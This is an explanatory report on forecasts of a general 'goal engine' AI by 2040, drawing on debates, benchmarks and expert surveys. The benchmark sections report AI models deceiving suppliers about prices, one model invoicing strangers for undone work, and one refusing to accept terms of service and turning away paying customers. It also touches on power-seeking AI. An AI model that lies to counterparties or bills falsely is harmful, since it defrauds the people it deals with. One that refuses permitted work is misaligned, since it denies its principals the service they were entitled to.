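# Will a world-class AI goal engine exist by 2040? The progress it would take and the dispute over timing

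## The claim that a world-class goal engine will exist by 2040

A goal engine is a general-purpose AI system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and chooses those that best achieve a given goal. The term comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. People have been trying to predict when similar machines will arrive for decades. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project.

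Shapira gave the same year in a spring 2026 debate with Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and fitness entrepreneur who also comments on AI. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, Shapira (2026) predicted a "world-class goal engine that's going to be around by 2040" and added, "We both think that." Israetel had already agreed on the date, replying "Absolutely" when Shapira suggested that AI in 2040 would look to people as today's society would look to someone from biblical times. He said "Nope" right after Shapira's prediction, but he was answering a different point, about what would happen if someone pointed the engine at a bad goal.

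Agreement between two podcasters is weak evidence about the date. Their exchange is useful because it separates an AI system's power from its aims, which lets readers consider its power alone.

### The engine and the steering

Shapira compares an AI system to a Porsche, which is not built for one particular trip. The maker supplies the engine, and the driver picks the destination. He holds that most of what goes on inside an AI system is likewise a search for paths to an objective, while a much smaller part, the steering, sets the objective. When Israetel complained that ChatGPT refuses to make pornographic pictures, Shapira answered that the refusal comes from a "relatively tiny module" and that the rest is just intelligence. He also expects the engine to be general, because a very capable system has to cope with opponents who may try anything and so cannot rely on a fixed set of responses.

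Israetel accepted Shapira's description of the engine itself ("that's fine") but doubted that it could be separated so cleanly from its steering. He pointed out that ChatGPT can explain why it refuses requests, and said that a system that understood people deeply would notice if an error had reversed its goal. This disagreement is about safety and hardly affects the date, since a system with its steering built deep inside would still be an engine.

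The idea goes back to 2023, when Shapira warned about "goal-to-action mappers" in a debate recorded that August and later released by Doom Debates as *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power?*. In a May 2026 livestream, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, he credited the car argument to a post that had convinced him, and admitted that it convinces few other people. The post is *Steering systems* (2023), published on the forum LessWrong by Max H, according to a later post there, *Steering subsystems*. Its vocabulary is the opposite of Shapira's, because it uses "steering" for the power to bring about outcomes, which he calls the engine.

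Max H sketches how such a system could work, using the example of one that controls a web browser. A planner proposes a few actions, a world model predicts the state each would lead to, and an evaluation function scores those states. The program repeats this from the promising states, carrying out some actions in the browser to keep its predictions accurate, until it reaches a state that scores above a target. A short piece of code, which a single programmer could write, joins the parts into a system that pursues a goal, even though none of them has to pursue one by itself. The system's power and its goal can be changed separately, the first by plugging in a better world model and the second by replacing the evaluation function.

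This design turns the car analogy into a mechanism, but it assumes a planner and a world model that already perform at human level or above, and building those is the hard part. It gives a reason to think the last step would be short once they exist, but no reason to expect them by any particular year.

Shapira's own 2023 version was called goal-completeness, after Turing-completeness in computer science. A Turing-complete machine can run any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In 1976, the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits built for that one game. Later games ran as software on general-purpose processors, and eventually microwave ovens and toothbrushes used such processors too, because all of these jobs turned out to be information processing. Shapira expects AI to converge in the same way on systems that accept any goal as input and output actions that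 effectively achieve it.

Critics replied with the no-free-lunch theorem. If every function that assigns values to a finite set of options is equally likely, no search method beats blind guessing on average, because the values already seen carry no information about the rest. If goals are functions of this kind, a machine that acts at random does as well as a superintelligence, averaged over all conceivable goals. Shapira answered that the same pedantry would rule out Turing-completeness, since most conceivable outputs are random strings too long for any computer on earth to print. His standard is a score far better than chance across a very broad range of goals, which humans achieve and other animals do not. The answer works, but it makes generality a matter of degree. "Any goal" now means a wide range of goals with some structure to exploit, and a forecaster has to specify how wide that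 range is.

An engineer raised the more practical doubt that product designers tend to choose the simplest component that does the job, because they can debug it when it fails. Shapira replied that people will use general systems because these will outperform narrow ones. Either way, the history of computer chips is a guide to the direction of change but offers little guidance on its speed.

### Data centres first, the physical world later

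Israetel expects rapid progress at first and much slower progress afterwards. In February 2026 he had written that artificial superintelligence was likely that year and almost certain in 2027. He used the term narrowly, to mean AI that does many important kinds of computer work far faster than people and about as well or better. In the debate he said he expected AI in data centres to be superintelligent by almost every measure in 2028, and useful robots to be in factories and homes by 2030.

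Running the physical economy without people would take longer because, as he put it, "atoms are harder than bits". Someone has to mine the lithium and tantalum that go into electronics, and leaving that to machines would take hundreds of millions more robots than the world has. He said that, if he was being wildly optimistic, AI might become independent of human industry in five to ten years, or perhaps fifteen, which means between 2031 and 2041. Shapira said his own timeline was a little shorter, and probably within a factor of two of that estimate.

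The slow half of this timetable need not delay a goal engine. Shapira observed that an AI without a body can pay people online to act for it, and Israetel agreed. *Steering systems* makes the same point with the example of a person in a room who has only a computer and is told to get a house built at some address. That person can take a remote programming job and use the wages to hire builders. A goal engine has to choose actions well and have a way to get them done, but it can rely on other people to do them.

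### Three claims in one sentence

Shapira's prediction combines claims about how general AI will be, how capable it will be and when, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right. AI could be excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at goals that depend on reading a political situation. It could accept any goal but pursue most of them no better than a competent office worker. It could also become both general and world-class, but not until 2055.

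"World-class" is the vaguest part of the claim. *Steering systems* sets a low bar: better, even if only slightly, than a smart human who starts with the same available actions. The comparison with biblical times sets a much higher one, a gap as wide as that between civilisations. The ordinary sense of the word falls between them, at the level of the best people in each field, and forecasters have tried hardest to predict when AI will reach that level. Israetel said yes to the highest bar, so his agreement covers the lower ones too, but it isn't a separate estimate for any of them.

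### What forecasters date instead

Nobody surveys experts about goal engines, so evidence on timing must come from related milestones. AGI is the best known of these but the least useful. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

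Careful forecasters therefore prefer milestones that someone could check. Large surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, reads as covering physical and creative work as well as science. The AI Futures Project defines two of its milestones by what a company would choose to do, so they depend on cost, speed and reliability as well as skill. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder this way, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher.

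| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather keep AI for coding than keep its human software engineers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI |
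| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it can come before or after a goal engine. Specialised systems could together transform the economy even if none of them could pursue a goal outside its specialty, while a goal engine that its owners kept in a laboratory would change very little. HLMI is a stricter standard than a goal engine in one respect, because it requires machines to do physical work such as bricklaying and nursing more cheaply than people, whereas a goal engine could hire people to do that work. It is less strict in that separate machines, each good at its own task, would meet the definition.

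The Automated Coder falls furthest short of a world-class goal engine. Coding is one field, tests can check much of the work, and somebody else decides what the program is for. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. That is much closer to choosing actions by their consequences, but research is still one field, and such a system might be very bad at negotiating a contract. It matters to the 2040 claim mainly because it could speed up work on everything else a goal engine needs.

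Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest match to a world-class goal engine. Its definition covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", which include strategy, management and persuasion, and it does not require robots. The remaining difference is that a goal engine pursues one goal through all of these tasks for years, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI only has to do each task well on request. Whether AI that can do the tasks would become a goal engine is a separate dispute.

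Some of the spread in public forecasts comes from people confusing one milestone with another, though Wesney's claim that this explains almost all of it is too strong. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. But at the end of 2025, two members of the AI Futures Project disagreed by more than two years while using the same model and the same definition of the Automated Coder. Eli Lifland's median was mid-2032 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was late 2029, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

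### How to read a median

A median forecast is the date m by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so F(m) = 1/2, where F(t) is the probability that it has happened by time t. The median doesn't specify the probability for any other date.

Two hypothetical forecasters in 2026 both give 2040 as their median date. One thinks a world-class goal engine depends on a discovery that has the same chance of coming each year, so a median fourteen years away implies a chance of about 4.8% a year. The other expects steady, predictable progress and draws a bell curve that peaks at 2040, with a standard deviation of five years.

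| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every year | 18% | 50% | 81% |
| Bell curve around 2040 | 2% | 50% | Over 99% |

The forecaster who expects a discovery has more reason to prepare for the event as early as 2030, but also more reason to think it may not have happened by 2060. If nothing has happened by 2030, this forecaster's median moves to 2044, because the wait starts over, while the second forecaster's stays at 2040.

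A median also differs from the mode, the single most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, a January 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, lists the two separately. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their *AI 2027* scenario in the year they thought most likely, while their medians were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

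AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, with a long tail of late dates. Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The rise from 10% to 50% spans five years, while the rise from 50% to 90% spans more than fifty. He has since moved to much earlier dates. Shapira said he felt confident, which requires a median well before 2040, because a forecaster whose median is 2040 gives the claim only even odds. Even Lifland's December 2025 forecast, with a median more than seven years before 2040, implied less than a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by that year, and an Automated Coder falls well short of a goal engine.

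When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. Shapira's claim has no such condition, so its probability has to include the chance of a slowdown. Someone who sees a 90% chance of a world-class goal engine by 2040 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2040, should put the overall chance at 72%.

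## What such a system would have to be able to do

Forecasting a goal engine requires a list of testable abilities. Building a profitable company from nothing requires all of them, and the result is easy to measure in dollars. The definition of a goal engine includes only predicting consequences and choosing actions, but building a company also requires working toward a goal for months, competing with rivals, learning unfamiliar trades and usually moving physical things.

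| Ability | What a founder needs it for |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Judging who will buy, and at what price |
| Planning | Picking a product and a sequence of steps out of countless possibilities |
| Long-running operation | Keeping orders, accounts and promises straight for months |
| Competition | Coping with rivals and suppliers who react |
| Learning | Picking up a new trade, with its rules and its jargon |
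| Physical action | Making, storing and delivering goods |

A human founder who is bad at one of these can hire someone who is good at it, and an AI could do the same if it first noticed the weakness.

### Predicting what an action will lead to

An ideal goal engine would pick the action a that maximizes Σ P(o | a) × V(o), summed over all possible outcomes o. V(o) is how well an outcome serves the goal, and whoever sets the goal supplies it. The system has to supply P(o | a), the probability of that outcome if the system takes action a.

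The best-known test of AI predictions is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. Every question is about the future, so no model can have seen the answer in training. Software generates some questions from data such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events that call for judgement. Forecasters answer with probabilities, and their score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

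The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best AI on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. That lead equaled about one year of AI progress, and the institute extrapolated that AI would draw level in November 2026, give or take about a year. By July 2026, sooner than projected, a system from the company Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

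For the human side of this comparison, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical extrapolation since. This is the main complaint in *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by running professionals and AI programs on the same questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 0.26 points by summer 2026, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

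AI now predicts public events over the next few months about as well as the best human forecasters, but a founder has the harder task of predicting the effects of their own actions. Someone who forecasts a carmaker's deliveries has no effect on them, so forecasting contests measure P(o), the probability of an outcome, and leave out the action. A founder deciding whether to halve the company's price has to estimate what will happen in both cases, and only ever sees one of them. Tests in which an AI runs a business come closer to measuring this skill, because each prediction leads to a decision that earns or loses money.

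### Running a business for a year, or for three days

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model that loses track of its plans will do badly.

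In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table, finishing the year with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. The best score has risen by roughly $820 a month, but newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor's $11,182, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Results in real businesses have been worse. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an AI in charge of a shop. The shop lost money in the first phase because the AI's mistakes added up and customers talked it into discounts. The second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles were all introduced at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

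Starting a company is harder than running a shop that someone else has set up. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. One of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. Almost all the models were idle most of the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

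The most careful test so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Three models each started five companies with $1,000 per company. Every company had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models had to come up with their own ideas, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The rules banned cold emails. After 77 hours all 15 companies had lost money, a total of $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models.

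| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first in a 77-hour contest between AI models running real businesses. It spent only $65 per company on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf and turned away paying customers, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Andon Labs concluded that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." That strategy worked for 77 hours but would guarantee failure over a year, so a short contest can rank the models in the wrong order.

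Fable's results are better evidence of how far AI has to go. Most of its revenue came from two sensible ideas, energy-code reports that builders need for permits and funeral programmes printed the same day. But only 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and Fable's five companies would have lost roughly $70 between them instead of $1,013, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either. At a bit less than half the ordinary human rate, Fable's selling was well below world-class but no longer hopeless.

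The simulated and real results differ so much partly because the simulation leaves out some of a founder's work. The vending machine already stands on a street where customers pass, and a formula based on season, weather and price sets how many of them buy. A real founder has to find out whether anyone wants the product at all. AI models also still struggle with ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

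### Opponents who adapt

Andon Labs also runs a version of its vending test in which several models operate machines at the same location and can undercut one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol won three of four games in September 2026 and averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made on its own. Grok 4.7 made 25% less than it did on its own and Opus 5.5 made 12% less, but all three models still made at least 15 times their starting sum.

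Some of the profit came from tricks that would work less well on real opponents. Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5 telling a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another run it claimed a discount that its supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. Real wholesalers know roughly what their competitors charge, and they remember who lied to them. The opponents in these games are also AI models, so the results don't show how a model would do against an experienced shopkeeper.

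### New trades and physical work

Fable could write permit reports for builders because its training data covered building codes. A company that lasts for years also has to learn things that nobody has written down, such as which customers pay late and why the last product failed. There is a separate dispute over whether AI can do this without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training.

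Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that combines learning with physical work. A language model controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote while practising. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so a model that had only memorised the practice room would fail.

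Earlier results with a real robot were poor. In Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs test, language models directed a robot through simple household jobs such as passing the butter. People completed the jobs 95% of the time and the best model 40%, according to *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026), an April blog post. The models' main weakness was a poor sense of space, and some turned in circles until they were lost. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 40% is probably out of date.

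Even if robots stay clumsy, an AI that can pay people to do the physical work could still build a company, though some goals would cost more and take longer.

### What "world-class" means in chess and Go

"World-class" has an exact meaning in chess and Go, because a machine qualifies when it beats one of the best players alive in a match. Machines have gone from amateur to champion in both games.

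| Stage | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Beats beginners or weak amateurs | 1967 | 1968 |
| Plays like a strong amateur | 1977 | About 2009 |
| Beats a champion in a match | 1997 | 2016 |
| Time from strong amateur to champion | 20 years | About 7 years |

In chess, the program Mac Hack began playing in human tournaments in 1967, and a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in 1977. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, a program first beat a novice in 1968, but it took four decades for programs to compete with good club players. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

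Chess suited the methods programmers already had. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, so a program can look several moves ahead, count, and choose the line that comes out best. Faster computers looked further ahead and played better, and progress was steady enough to extrapolate. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Searching deeper also helped very little in Go, because no simple count shows who is ahead in the middle of a game.

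Go programs improved when researchers found new ways to judge a position. From 2006, programs did this by playing many random games from the position and counting how often each side won. AlphaGo added neural networks, trained on human games and games against itself, to pick out moves to consider and estimate who was likely to win. In 1997, before these advances, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did so nineteen years later.

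The equivalent of a championship match for a goal engine would be to give it and the best people in a field the same goal, money and time, and see whether it does at least as well. In business, its opponents would be founders who have already built several successful companies. Today's models are at best amateurs by that standard. If they count as strong amateurs in 2026, which is generous, they would become world-class in 2033 if they improved as fast as Go programs did, and in 2046 if they improved as fast as chess programs did. Shapira's date lies between the two. Two games are a small sample, though, and both give a clear result within hours, while a founder may wait years to learn whether a company was a good idea.

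A goal engine also needs several abilities at once, so it can't exist until the last of them is ready. If prediction, planning, long-running operation, competition and learning each had a 90% chance of reaching world-class level by 2040, and the five were independent, the chance of getting all of them in time would be 59%. But the same models supply all five, and an advance in one tends to help the others, so the combined chance would be between 59% and 90%.

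### No system is good at every goal

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997, imply that even a system that beat the best people in every field would not be good at every conceivable goal. They still allow Shapira's more modest standard of doing well across a very broad range of goals.

If an action can lead to any of a million outcomes, and a goal labels each outcome good or bad, there are 2^1,000,000 possible goals. At most 2^8,000 of them can be written down in a thousand characters, at eight bits per character, which is no more than one in 2^992,000. Nearly all the rest are lists of labels without any pattern, which nobody could describe briefly, let alone want. An average over all goals mostly reflects these, so it gives almost no information about how well a system could do on the goals people have.

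The people who raise the theorems still have a point, because real goals have different kinds of structure, and a method that exploits one kind can be useless for another. Deep Blue's way of judging a chess position would have been no help in Go. Later systems were more flexible. DeepMind's MuZero used a single method to learn chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules. But these games all have a score and quick feedback, so MuZero's success doesn't settle whether one system can also handle companies, courtrooms and laboratories. Finding out will take experiments, since the theorems don't settle it either, and they give no reason to choose a later date.

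### One planner or many services

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids the problem of "every goal" by asking for less. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines an "advanced, planning, strategically aware" system by three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as science, engineering, business strategy, hacking or persuasion.
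- **Agentic planning:** it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to show what gaining or losing power would lead to. It could work out what would happen if it had more computing power about as well as a person could, and it uses such answers in its plans.

AlphaGo and MuZero pass the planning test, but AlphaGo models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't pass unless it writes the plan to further some objective. Carlsmith only requires a system to come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. It doesn't have to plan all the time, have long-term aims, or contain an explicit formula for its goal.

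A world-class goal engine would almost certainly meet Carlsmith's definition, since a world-class founder has to understand how more money and staff would help. But a system could also meet the definition without being able to run a small business, if it outdid everyone at hacking and persuasion and planned with strategic awareness. Systems that meet the definition should therefore arrive no later than a world-class goal engine. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building them would be possible and affordable by 2070. Someone who shared that view could not consistently give a world-class goal engine by 2040 more than a 65% chance, but the estimate is older than all the results in this section.

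K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that a single agent needs to have all these abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a world of many AI services, each of which does a limited job and then stops. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection can improve quickly and eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. A founder in this world would buy a sales forecast from one service and a product design from another, have others place the advertisements and keep the accounts, and make the big decisions personally.

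Carlsmith accepts much of this. He agrees that many valuable tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning, and that specialised systems often have advantages. He also allows a single planner to consist of parts that don't plan by themselves, so a collection of services could meet his definition if it pursued an objective as a whole. But he still expects pressure towards planning systems, because planning helps with many of the tasks people want done, and training a system that plans may be the most efficient way to do them.

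If Drexler is right, every ability in the table could be on sale well before 2040 without anyone having built a world-class goal engine, because people would still be choosing the plan and coordinating the services. The business tests suggest that the remaining step is bigger than *Steering systems* makes it look. The paper describes it as a short program that connects a planner to a world model. In 2026 AI could forecast about as well as professionals, and the models in Andon Labs' test could build a website, buy advertisements and take payments, but none of them could yet combine those skills into a company that made money.

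## What surveys, markets and forecasting panels predict

Group forecasts for the milestones most similar to a world-class goal engine range from about 2028 to 2116. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because the organisers asked different questions, of different people, at different times.

### The forecasts side by side

The largest survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered that October. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Interpolating linearly between those points gives a chance of roughly 36% by 2040.

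The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel about AGI, using an unusually precise definition. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is closer to a goal engine than HLMI is, although it doesn't require AI to match the very best people.

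In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. The experts' forecast is later once it includes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, with about a 22% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

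The same panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that the impact will be at the level of electricity (level 8), 24% that it will be at the level of agriculture (level 9) and 11% that it will be at the level of the rise of humans (level 10). A technology comparable to the Industrial Revolution belongs somewhere between electricity and agriculture, so their chance of transformative AI by 2040 is between 35% (levels 9 and 10) and 70% (all three levels). That is well above their 22% for AGI, and the two forecasts are consistent only if AI can transform the economy without being able to do every desk job.

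Metaculus users compete for accuracy scores and don't stake money, although the site is often called a prediction market. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 of them forecast the first "general AI system" for November 2030, with the middle half of the probability falling between March 2028 and October 2036. That implies a chance of more than 75% by 2040. According to Longterm Wiki, a single system has to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and score highly on two older benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of programming. A system could meet all these criteria and still lose money in Andon Labs' business tests.

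On a separate question, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later. Together those medians put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI system. Different people answered the questions, and only the definition of the general system requires a robot, so this odd order reflects the definitions more than the likely course of AI.

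Two other groups gave dates as early as these or earlier. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people around the start of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% of them expected it by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Some of them may have thought it only slightly more likely than not. In November 2026, Sentinel, a small team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

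| Who | When | Milestone | Median | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | About 36% |
| 421 AI Digest readers (Epoch AI) | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 | Over 50% |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | About 2057 (2050 if it comes before 2100) | About 22% |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | Over 75% |
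| Sentinel (Croxton) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Over 50% |

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They gave this range instead of a median. By AGI they meant AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, a lower bar than LEAP's. They reviewed about 300 documents, including existing surveys and forecasts, and then looked for shortages of computing power, data or ideas that would rule the range out. Their range shouldn't count as an independent forecast, because it rests partly on the same opinions as the table.

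### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

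*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the fact that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey's instructions for both questions were to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have ignored the instructions. It seems more likely that they thought of work like translating a page or proving a theorem when they read "every task", and of surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

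The same survey can be used to present AI researchers as sceptics or as believers, because its forecast for 2040 depends heavily on whether the question asks about every task or every occupation. The combined forecast for every occupation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which works out at about 12% by 2040, a third of the figure for every task.

Smaller changes in wording also affect estimates. AI Impacts gave some researchers a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. Sarma and colleagues say such framing effects can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. A ten-year shift could bring a median of 2047 forward to 2037.

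The organisers also have to turn thousands of answers into one curve. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 60%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Their average is 37% and their median is 20%. Both are valid summaries, but the average makes the group sound almost twice as confident as the median does.

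Panel forecasts can be misread, even by careful readers. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer. A reader objected that this misreported the result. The panel had predicted what share of its members would later pick the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened, so an expert who was sure progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

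### Who answers

The AI Digest's respondents and the AI researchers gave median dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, which attract people who already think AI will matter enormously. Three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. They also answered over a year later than the researchers. The milestone may have differed slightly too. Epoch AI describes it as covering every task, seemingly including robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same survey's milestone as covering every cognitive task. A respondent who left out robotics would give an earlier date.

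A survey by Anthropic comes closer to isolating the effect of who answers, because two groups answered the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff see more of the technology than the public does, but they also chose to work at a company that is betting on rapid progress. The survey can't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from self-selection. Both could also explain part of the gap between researchers and enthusiasts.

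### How the medians have moved since 2020

| Milestone | Earlier medians | Latest median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI researchers) | 2060 in 2022 | 2047 in 2023 |
| Every occupation (AI researchers) | 2164 in 2022 | 2116 in 2023 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | About 2051 in early 2020, later January 2026 | September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Mid-2030 in about 2025, April 2033 in February 2026 | November 2030 |
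| Superhuman AI (Sentinel) | 2031 | About 2028 |

Forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates, with the biggest shifts coming as chatbots became popular. The researchers' median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with ChatGPT's release in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that ChatGPT surprised these experts as much as it surprised everyone else.

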